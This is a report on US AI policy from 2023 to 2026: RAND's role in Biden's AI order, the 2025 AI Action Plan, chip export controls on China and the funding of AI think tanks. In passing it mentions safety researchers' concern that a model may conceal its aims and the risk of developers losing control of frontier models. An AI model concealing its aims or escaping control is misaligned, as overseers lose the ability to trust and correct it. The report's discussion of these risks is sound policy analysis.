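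In April 2023 Alstott sent several recipients a licensing proposal and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the proposal was not yet final and said that RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. On 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott presented six proposals to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

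| Alstott's proposal | Biden's order |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who is running very large jobs | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; the Commerce Department drafts a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Developers above 10^26 operations describe their protections, with no minimum standard |
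| Independent assessors check these models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results, and the government cannot hold a model back |
| Companies and government share safety problems under a legal safe harbour | Nothing comparable in the sections on AI testing and reporting |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines check their customers | A screening framework that includes customer checks, backed by conditions on federal research funding |
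| Sellers screen synthetic genes above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covers sequences |

The order took up at least five of the six proposals' subjects, mostly in a weaker form, and left out the most demanding idea, an outside assessment that could block a release. Its cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second. A leading chip of 2023 performed about 10^15 in ordinary training, so the threshold meant roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore overstated the match when he wrote to Matheny that the order captured all six proposals.

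The number 10^26 is the best textual evidence of RAND's influence, since few people would arrive at it independently. It is not conclusive, because RAND may already have been exchanging drafts with the White House when Alstott testified, so either could have taken the figure from the other.

According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". A spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting rule. Matheny and the spokesperson both acknowledged that RAND had contributed, although Matheny had reason to impress his staff and the spokesperson had reason to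 play the matter down. Cruz's letter relies on Politico's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

RAND probably shaped the reporting rule but probably did not prompt the order itself. The White House had already obtained promises of safety testing from seven leading developers in July 2023, and an executive order was the obvious next step for a president who could not count on Congress. Other sections of the order dealt at length with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so RAND's influence on section 4 did not crowd out present harms as Venkatasubramanian had feared.

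### What outlived the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Some of the work did not depend on the order. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to test advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. State legislators used the order's 10^26 threshold in their own bills.

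### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Within days of taking office, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan to replace Biden's policy. The job went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which hired Dean Ball as a senior adviser in mid-April 2025. MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI, Emerging Tech Advisor* reports that Ball had been a research fellow at Mercatus, the centre that had promoted "permissionless innovation" eight years earlier. He had also worked for the right-of-centre Hoover Institution and Manhattan Institute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, he called himself a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist who still worried about where AI might lead.

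In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview he gave soon after leaving, Ball described how he wrote the plan. OSTP had 25 or 30 staff and controlled no large budget, but it "held the pen", which for most of the process meant that Ball drafted the text and decided between conflicting agency comments. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which split the work into 20 to 40 small reviews running in parallel. Few people outside the White House saw the whole document until the end.

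This method made the plan unusually dependent on what its drafter already believed. Ball said he had done most of the research behind it before he joined the government. By late April, roughly two weeks after he started, the draft was about 75 per cent similar to the version Trump published on 23 July. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas and that people have to arrive with them "fully baked".

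The government also received more than 10,000 public comments. Ball found a few of them extremely useful, and mentioned some on electricity for data centres. Comments could fill gaps in his knowledge, but he had little time to reconsider the plan's direction. Employing the person who would later write the plan was worth more to a think tank than sending him a comment.

On 11 August Ball left to become a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank on the technology-minded right where he had worked before. FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) credits him with a key role in drafting the plan. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, notes in *Dean Ball* that FAI took part in the AI working group for Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term. Ball next agreed to lead a new team at OpenAI on frontier AI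 policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He remained a non-resident fellow at FAI.

Stretton's objection to Horizon applies only in part to Ball. Horizon pays its fellows, but no outside donor paid Ball's White House salary. He did move from a think tank to government, though, and within a year of leaving the White House he was working for a company that the plan affected.

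### The plan's safety items and their origins

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mostly about building data centres, removing regulation and getting agencies and companies to use AI. Its safety items take up a few of its more than 20 pages and cover evaluation, interpretability and biosecurity.

The plan gave CAISI the task of testing frontier models for national security risks together with their developers. It also asked NIST for guidance that would let agencies run their own tests, and proposed meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), a university centre that does think tank work, had made a similar request in its public submission that March. It wanted "AISI or its equivalent" to develop ways of testing models for biological dangers, wording that allowed for the AI Safety Institute to be renamed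 or replaced. But the centre was asking Trump's staff to continue existing work. Its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out that the item resembles one in Biden's national security memorandum on AI.

The biosecurity proposals centre on companies that make DNA to order. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting a supplier's word. OSTP would also help suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. Johns Hopkins had asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the screening framework that came out of Biden's order. In its *Public Comment Response to RFI*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called for American leadership on screening abroad. Both submissions arrived early enough to influence the proposals,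 but the proposals can't be credited to either one. Alstott had made much the same case in 2023, and in May 2025 Trump had signed a separate order on biological research that directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

The origin of the plan's material on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, is harder to trace. The plan states that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The concern was common by 2025. Safety researchers had raised it for years, and Alstott had told senators in 2023 that the science of interpreting AI was in its infancy. Only the proposed programme is specific enough to identify a source, and a submission that described the same three agencies in the same roles would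 be good evidence of where it came from.

The plan justifies the research on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A safety researcher would more likely start from the danger that a model is concealing its aims, but both concerns would justify many of the same experiments. Ball had argued in November 2024 that Republicans might be more receptive to AI safety than a Harris administration. He told Statecraft that Democrats needed a story about why a catastrophe mattered to each of their interest groups, while Republicans responded to large aims, such as keeping humans in control of AI.

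The safety items found support across ideological lines. The free-market R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* approved of the evaluations of frontier models. R Street opposes premature regulation and could easily have seen government testing before release as an example of it, but these tests were voluntary and their stated aim was national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety-focused advocacy group, welcomed the money for interpretability but warned that penalties for states with "onerous" AI rules would deepen partisan divisions.

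Ball's role is better documented than RAND's, because he has described it in detail. But the claim that he was in charge of the draft for most of the process is his own, and it benefits him. His superiors, including OSTP's director Michael Kratsios, decided what the president would endorse, and Trump had settled on the aim of American dominance in AI before Ball arrived. The safety items are better evidence of what Ball added, since a plan devoted to speed could have omitted interpretability without annoying anyone powerful. That evidence is circumstantial, though, and would be stronger if one of his superiors had said that he urged their inclusion.

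### What was kept, renamed and dropped

Government testing of frontier models and the screening of synthetic DNA stayed mostly the same in substance under the two presidents. Both documents also called for testbeds, secure settings for trying out AI systems. The testing body changed its name, and officials talked less about "safety" and more about "security". The change was partly in content. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from matters such as aligning AI with human values to protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The Action Plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

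Compulsory reporting disappeared, and so did the order's protections against discrimination, which progressive groups had valued most. The plan did not replace the 10^26 rule. Its recommendations did not bind the agencies, and Ball called it a document of "shoulds" with no "shalls". In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing with Kratsios on how well the agencies were carrying out the plan.

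The administration moved back towards Biden's position in 2026, as models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, comparing the approach to the approval of new drugs. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump backed away from signing an order on the subject later that month, after lobbying by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks.

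Trump signed an order on 2 June that lets officials test new AI models if the company agrees. Companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they release it to trusted partners, and a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models qualify. Biden's order had required companies to hand over their own test results but did not let officials test the models.

Progressive researchers raised an objection similar to the one Raji had made in 2023. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) called government oversight long overdue but argued that laboratory tests of a few "frontier" models would miss much of the harm AI does once people use it. Ball, by then at OpenAI, was criticized from within the administration he had served. In July, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that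 a senior official and a key adviser were attacking his views on regulation.

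## Limits on chip sales to China

The Biden administration limited chip sales to China in October 2022. Those limits have lasted much longer than Biden's reporting rule for frontier models, which lasted less than fifteen months. Trump has loosened the limits more than once, but by early December 2026 Congress was close to enacting stricter ones. The 2022 limits are also the clearest case of safety-focused groups and China hawks backing the same measure.

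### Why chips are a point of control

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Software is easy to copy and researchers can change employers, but every chip has to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan makes them, using machines from ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and a few American firms. The United States and its allies therefore control what Contrary Research, an investment firm's research group, calls "a handful of chokepoints". By closing one, they can limit how much AI a rival trains without knowing what the rival is building. The rival can partly offset the limit with better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

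The Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence to sell either to China, and the department would normally refuse one for AI chips. The rule applied to chips that combined high processing speed with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The exchange speed matters because developers split training across many chips. The limits also applied to chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so a Chinese customer could not avoid them by ordering from TSMC.

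Nvidia responded by reducing the data rate of its A100 chip and selling the modified chip in China as the A800. It adapted its newer H100 in the same way, and the department banned both modified chips a year later (The Wire China, 2025).

### From think tank papers to a rule

Think tanks focused first on chipmaking equipment. CNAS recommended export controls on it in *The American AI Century*, in December 2019. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET argued that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should restrict this equipment together. They expected this to keep China reliant on imported advanced chips, which would give democracies some leverage over how China used them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a similar recommendation to Congress in March 2021, to keep the United States at least two generations ahead in chipmaking.

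Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny of CSET then joined the Biden administration, as did Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. According to The Wire China, officials were told as early as the presidential transition to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and former colleagues describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large centrist think tank, told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

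The rule's equipment controls closely match the published proposals. The near-total ban on selling AI chips went further than Khan and Flynn, who had wanted China to stay dependent on imported chips. Officials added the ban as an extension of the original plan. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

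The chip controls are stronger evidence of influence than RAND's drafts for Biden's AI order, because the people who wrote the proposals went on to write the policy. The government would probably have tightened controls somewhat without them. Trump's first administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made abroad with American technology, and McGuire says this showed that the government had the tools. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 also made officials hurry. CSET's alumni probably had their greatest effect on how far the controls reached.

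The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023. That month, Matheny, by then RAND's president, told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner.

### Two arguments for one measure

China hawks support limits on chip sales for military reasons. They argue that AI will improve weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, so selling advanced chips to China strengthens a rival that the United States may one day have to fight. China can't yet make enough good chips of its own, and the hawks want to keep it that way for as long as possible.

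Safety-focused groups base their case on the risks of the technology itself. If developers might lose control of a frontier model, it is safer for fewer of them to be able to build one. A comfortable lead would also let a country delay a release to test it properly, which it might not risk if it were barely ahead. If governments ever agree to limit AI, they will need something to count and inspect, and chips are the obvious choice. The Washington Examiner reports that many effective altruists also worry about China's military uses of AI and its lack of safeguards on research, which brings them close to the hawks.

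Hawks and safety researchers disagree about how to use the lead. Hawks would use it to move faster, whereas safety researchers would want to give up some of it to be more cautious. The controls may also make it harder to get the Chinese cooperation that a worldwide limit on AI would need. Beijing denounced the latest chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

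Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of the new safety-focused organisations were pushing for tighter chip controls. One of them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was coordinating with CNAS, according to a person familiar with the matter. In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne of IAPS and two CNAS researchers. It proposes building security features into AI chips that could help enforce export controls and, later, international rules on AI.

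One Horizon fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a chip bill in 2025. His staff did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon says host offices direct its fellows' work.

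### Revenue, substitution and smuggling

The controls cost American companies money. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, although Nvidia's dollar sales there almost tripled as the whole company grew. By September 2025 Nvidia stood to earn as much as $50 billion from China over the following year if Washington let it sell. Hawks accept the loss for the sake of security, and care less about its size than about whether the controls work.

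Free-market critics think that export controls won't work in the long run. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute argued that the controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop their own chips, which would then become standard in China and in the countries that buy from it. According to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025), Trump's officials and Nvidia similarly argued that Chinese firms that build on American chips stay dependent on American technology and do not turn to Huawei.

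McGuire replied in The Wire China that Huawei's chips were "nowhere near as good" and that Huawei could not make nearly enough of them, largely because of the limits on chipmaking machines. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy under Trump and Biden, pointed out that Beijing already aimed at self-reliance. On that view, selling American chips to China would only help it until it got there. The critics' argument is strongest against a ban on chips alone, because such a ban gives China a reason to build its own industry, while the controls on equipment make that difficult.

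Evasion of the export controls is a serious problem. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and resale in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies can also rent computing time on chips in other countries. Critics may conclude that the controls don't work, while hawks may conclude that the government should enforce them properly.

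The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is in line with the hawks' position. It would require a way to verify where exported chips are, through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

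Soon after leaving the White House, Dean Ball called the military rationale for the controls "a nice lie". He argued that China's army would get the computing power it needed regardless of the rules, and he thought the real purpose was economic competition.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a "diffusion" rule that extended chip controls to most of the world. Trump's officials thought it went too far and rescinded it in May. They then began to treat the limits on China partly as something to bargain with.

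| Nvidia chip | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | Blocked in 2022 |
| A800 and H800 | Adapted to fit the 2022 limits; blocked in October 2023 |
| H20 | Designed to fit the later limits; blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that July |
| H200 | Allowed case by case after a decision in December 2025; Nvidia had stopped these sales by December 2026 |
| Blackwell generation | Not allowed |

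Nvidia's H20 chip is less useful for training models than for running them, as a Lawfare podcast explained. Trump let Nvidia resume selling it to China during a trade truce in which China restored rare earth exports. Twenty policymakers and security specialists wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object, according to *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. The deal bothered even people who wanted looser controls. In *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*, the American Action Forum accepted that there might be good reasons to lift the ban, but argued that the payment cast doubt on the claim that security had ever justified it.

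The H200 was a bigger concession. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said it was six times better than the best chip then available to China and exceeded the control threshold ninefold. Brookings (2026) defended Trump's decision in February, arguing that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being imminent and that AI progress had reached a plateau. That year's advances in finding and exploiting software flaws showed that progress had not plateaued. The critics' case also doesn't depend on superintelligence, because models well short of it are useful for cyberattacks.

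### The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's campaign

Banks's bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Banks called it an "America First amendment". Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety-focused advocacy group, argued for it on the same grounds. Its president, Brad Carson, said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that chips were scarce, so every one sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use. Oren Cass, who leads a conservative think tank, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, also urged Congress to pass it.

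*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, an article for CSIS, objected that the bill protected domestic buyers, whereas the original controls were meant to keep the best chips from China. That description of the bill is fair, but protecting domestic buyers was also what made it appealing to Trump's supporters.

Nvidia attacked the bill's contents and also used its hawkish supporters' association with safety-focused groups against them. It said its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips, and it compared the bill to the diffusion rule, which it called "doomer science fiction". The New York Times (2025) described a lobbying campaign that portrayed a Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia and shocked the Republicans behind it.

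The Senate passed the measure as part of its annual defence bill. In November 2025 White House officials asked Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued against it in a meeting with Trump. Negotiators then dropped it from the final bill.

Researchers who favoured controls also described pressure from Nvidia. Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings the company's representatives dismissed its opponents as dumb or uninformed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025, and within an hour Nvidia asked him for a meeting. Hammond said its staff insisted there was no evidence of smuggling. Asking for a meeting is ordinary lobbying. There are also rumours that Nvidia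 tried to get critics fired, which would be far more serious, but nobody has produced proof. Even if the rumours are false, fear of the company could make researchers more cautious.

In January 2026 a group of right-wing influencers attacked another chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in near-identical posts. Two of the posts contained the same odd typing error. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) reported that there was no direct evidence that anyone had paid the influencers.

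Nvidia did not respond to that report. A company spokesperson told The Wire China that commercial chips threatened national security no more than jetliners or pickup trucks did, and that Biden's controls had cost the public billions in tax revenue and enriched Huawei. Huang had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

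### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from getting round the limits through data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a high risk of diversion. Sellers with deals under way have 90 days to get a licence.

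Congressional leaders have agreed to put three bills into this year's defence package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, but Congress has yet to pass the package. Faisal sets out their terms:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for others.
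- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, after giving allies 150 days to adopt similar controls.

The think tanks that support these bills can claim only part of the credit for the bills' progress. Huang resigned in November after reports of his relationship with a Chinese business associate whom American officials suspect of working for Beijing. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made the bills more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). But Banks had already got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill in July, so that measure was well advanced before the scandal.

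### Whether the hawks took up loss of control

The alliance gave safety-focused groups a shared policy, but there is little sign that it made hawkish think tanks worry about losing control of AI. In June 2026 David Feith, a former national security official under Trump, criticized the H20 reversal in congressional testimony that the Hudson Institute published. He complained that the United States had failed to deny advanced computing to its adversaries. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose safeguards concern those adversaries' military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities.

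CNAS discussed loss of control before the alliance formed. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* warned of it in 2018, four years before the chip rule. On the right, Hammond similarly called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety in 2023, two years before his report on smuggling.

Safety advocates have borrowed arguments from China hawks more often than the reverse. Carson defended the GAIN AI Act as a win for American competitiveness and security. Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member well known for her concern about safety, told Fortune (2025) that revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, supported the diffusion rule as a way to maintain "America's AI dominance". These arguments suit the audience, and the people making them may well believe them, but a hawk can accept them without thinking about what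 happens if an American company loses control of its own model.

The Commerce Department's November rule refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", but without the worry that usually accompanies the word "superintelligence". Its stated purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern from using these chips to train advanced models. Washington did become more willing to oversee American models in 2026, but a speaker in a ChinaTalk discussion attributed that change to the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

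## Who funds the think tanks on each side

Nvidia tried to discredit the GAIN AI Act by associating it with safety-focused groups. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the broader accusation that rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had documented hundreds of groups that favoured strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Weiss-Blatt put the donors' combined giving at more than $1 billion.

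That total includes money for studying the danger as well as campaigning about it, so it overstates what the donors spent on persuasion. Most of the persuasion was also aimed at elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging these institutions to take the risk seriously. That spending created a pool of people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The donors only recently began paying for social media videos aimed at the general public. Sacks was therefore probably wrong about public opinion, but the donors could well have influenced think tanks and federal offices.

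### What the records leave out

Private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, but most think tanks do not have to name their donors, so a gift is easier to trace through the foundation that gave it. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Filings published by ProPublica show that it paid out about $377 million for all its causes in one recent fiscal year and held $7.9 billion in assets. It pays for most of the grants recommended by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

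Companies and individuals do not file anything similar. A donor who wants privacy can also use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes the grant in its own name. DonorsTrust, which serves conservatives and libertarians, runs such funds.

Tax filings can miss major donors, as in the case of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the conservative think tank that Dean Ball joined after leaving the White House. Grantable's *Foundation for American Innovation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists three grantmakers that gave FAI about $470,000 between 2022 and 2024. The published grant records of Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mostly on Tallinn's behalf, show about $1.7 million for FAI over the same years, none of which appears in the profile. Some of that money may have arrived too late for the filings, but a reader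 who relied on them would conclude that FAI had no safety donors.

### Safety donors

Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to CSET in 2019 was unusually large. Its other policy grants include nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows and a $2.5 million gift to RAND, which had also received one in April 2023. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, put the $2.5 million into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy said it made the gift because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it and RAND was well placed to use the money. It did not attach a policy position to the grant.

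A smaller grant shows the same approach. *Wilson Center*, Longterm Wiki's copy of Open Philanthropy's record, describes $400,000 over two years for seminars on AI policy at the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan forum in Washington. Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would help "identify and empower influential experts", and called this a key part of its strategy. A donor who works this way can choose people whose judgement it already trusts, so it does not need to tell anyone what to think.

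Tallinn's money has reached a wider range of organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes $1 million for RAND's technology and security centre and $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group known for its polls. It also includes $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups that work on state bills. In 2024 Tallinn gave the Center for AI Safety and its advocacy arm together just over $5 million, including $300,000 for research "of relevance to the Bureau of Industry and Security", which administers the chip controls.

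Two of Tallinn's smaller grants went to recipients well outside the safety camp. In 2024 he gave $75,000 to the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where many critics of the industry present research on bias. The 2026 list includes $295,000 for the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Both were probably easier to fund because people at both already distrusted AI companies for their own reasons.

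### Foundations, the Koch network and companies

Progressive groups rely more on large general-purpose foundations. Ten of these, including the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, launched a joint fund called Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the fund announced its first $18.1 million in grants in May 2026. Data & Society, the research institute that criticized Trump's order on model testing, received $3 million to lead a public education programme about AI with the Digital Public Library of America. Twelve other grants were worth $500,000 each, and Griffin saw no sign of an open competition for them. The fund's plan implies average spending of $100 million a year, so the common view that safety groups are rich and their progressive critics are poor may soon be out of date.

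Large foundations also fund work by people who disagree with them. In May 2025, the Ford Foundation, known for its grants on inequality and civil rights, approved $1 million for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The grant was for general support, including "strengthening free enterprise".

Charles Koch, the industrialist who has done the most to fund libertarian policy research, co-founded the Cato Institute in the 1970s. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) publishes a list of major supporters that includes his network's grantmaker, Stand Together Trust, along with DonorsTrust and the conservative Bradley and Scaife foundations. FAI gives no amounts, so readers cannot use the list to compare the Koch network's funding with Open Philanthropy's. Even exact figures would not show how much of a general support grant paid for work on AI.

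The list of FAI's corporate supporters includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It does not separate donors from event sponsors, so a company on it may only have helped pay for a conference. Google and Microsoft have also given to Brookings, CNAS and ITIF, which differ in their views of AI risk.

These companies have differing interests. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz both support FAI but have funded opposite sides in this year's elections.

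That election money is separate from think tank funding and far larger. Much of it goes through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, started with over $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others but raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026. The group still had more than $31 million at mid-year (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*), but Brockman called off a second gift of $25 million. Safety groups and donors had spent $48 million by October. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* describes Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First, a nonprofit that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible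 Innovation co-founded. The sums are incomplete because groups such as Innovation Council Action, which Sacks backs, file under different rules, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

### The Foundation for American Innovation

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and relaunched under its present name in 2023. That June, Open Philanthropy recommended a $552,500 grant to FAI for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". This was a large sum for a conservative think tank to receive from a funder whose main donor is a prominent Democratic Party supporter.

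FAI received a second and final grant, of $423,500, in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation*. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" to help with FAI's running costs. Funders make such grants to give an organisation time to find other money.

FAI already had other donors, including Tallinn, who first supported it in late 2023. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists a grant for a podcast, and the Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists a much larger one for a project on American self-government. Both foundations give mostly to liberal causes, and neither grant was for work on AI.

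| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $552,500 | AI safety policy |
| Late 2023 | Tallinn | $189,000 | General support |
| June 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $165,000 | Podcast |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $423,500 | AI safety policy (exit grant) |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $518,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $777,000 | General support |
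| 2025 | Packard Foundation | $1,700,000 over two years | Project on federal government |
| 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz | $254,000 and $785,000 | General support |

Tallinn's 2024 grant to FAI was nearly as large as Open Philanthropy's first, and his 2025 grant was larger. FAI therefore kept its funding for AI safety work despite losing Open Philanthropy as a donor.

The last row is the most surprising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Tallinn and Moskovitz as the sources for 2026 and gives two amounts. If the amounts are in the same order as the names, Moskovitz gave $785,000 to a think tank that his foundation had stopped supporting two years earlier.

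### Good Ventures' withdrawal

The exit grant came a month after Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it said made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that its leaders had stretched themselves too thin, and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. The announcement did not name the sub-causes or mention politics. Its timing suggests that FAI was among the grantees affected, but neither funder gave a reason for the exit in its record of the grant.

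In the online discussion that followed, Moskovitz rejected the idea that he was only protecting his reputation, and said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money. One drawback he mentioned was anxiety about retribution for his national political work. He also said people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin.

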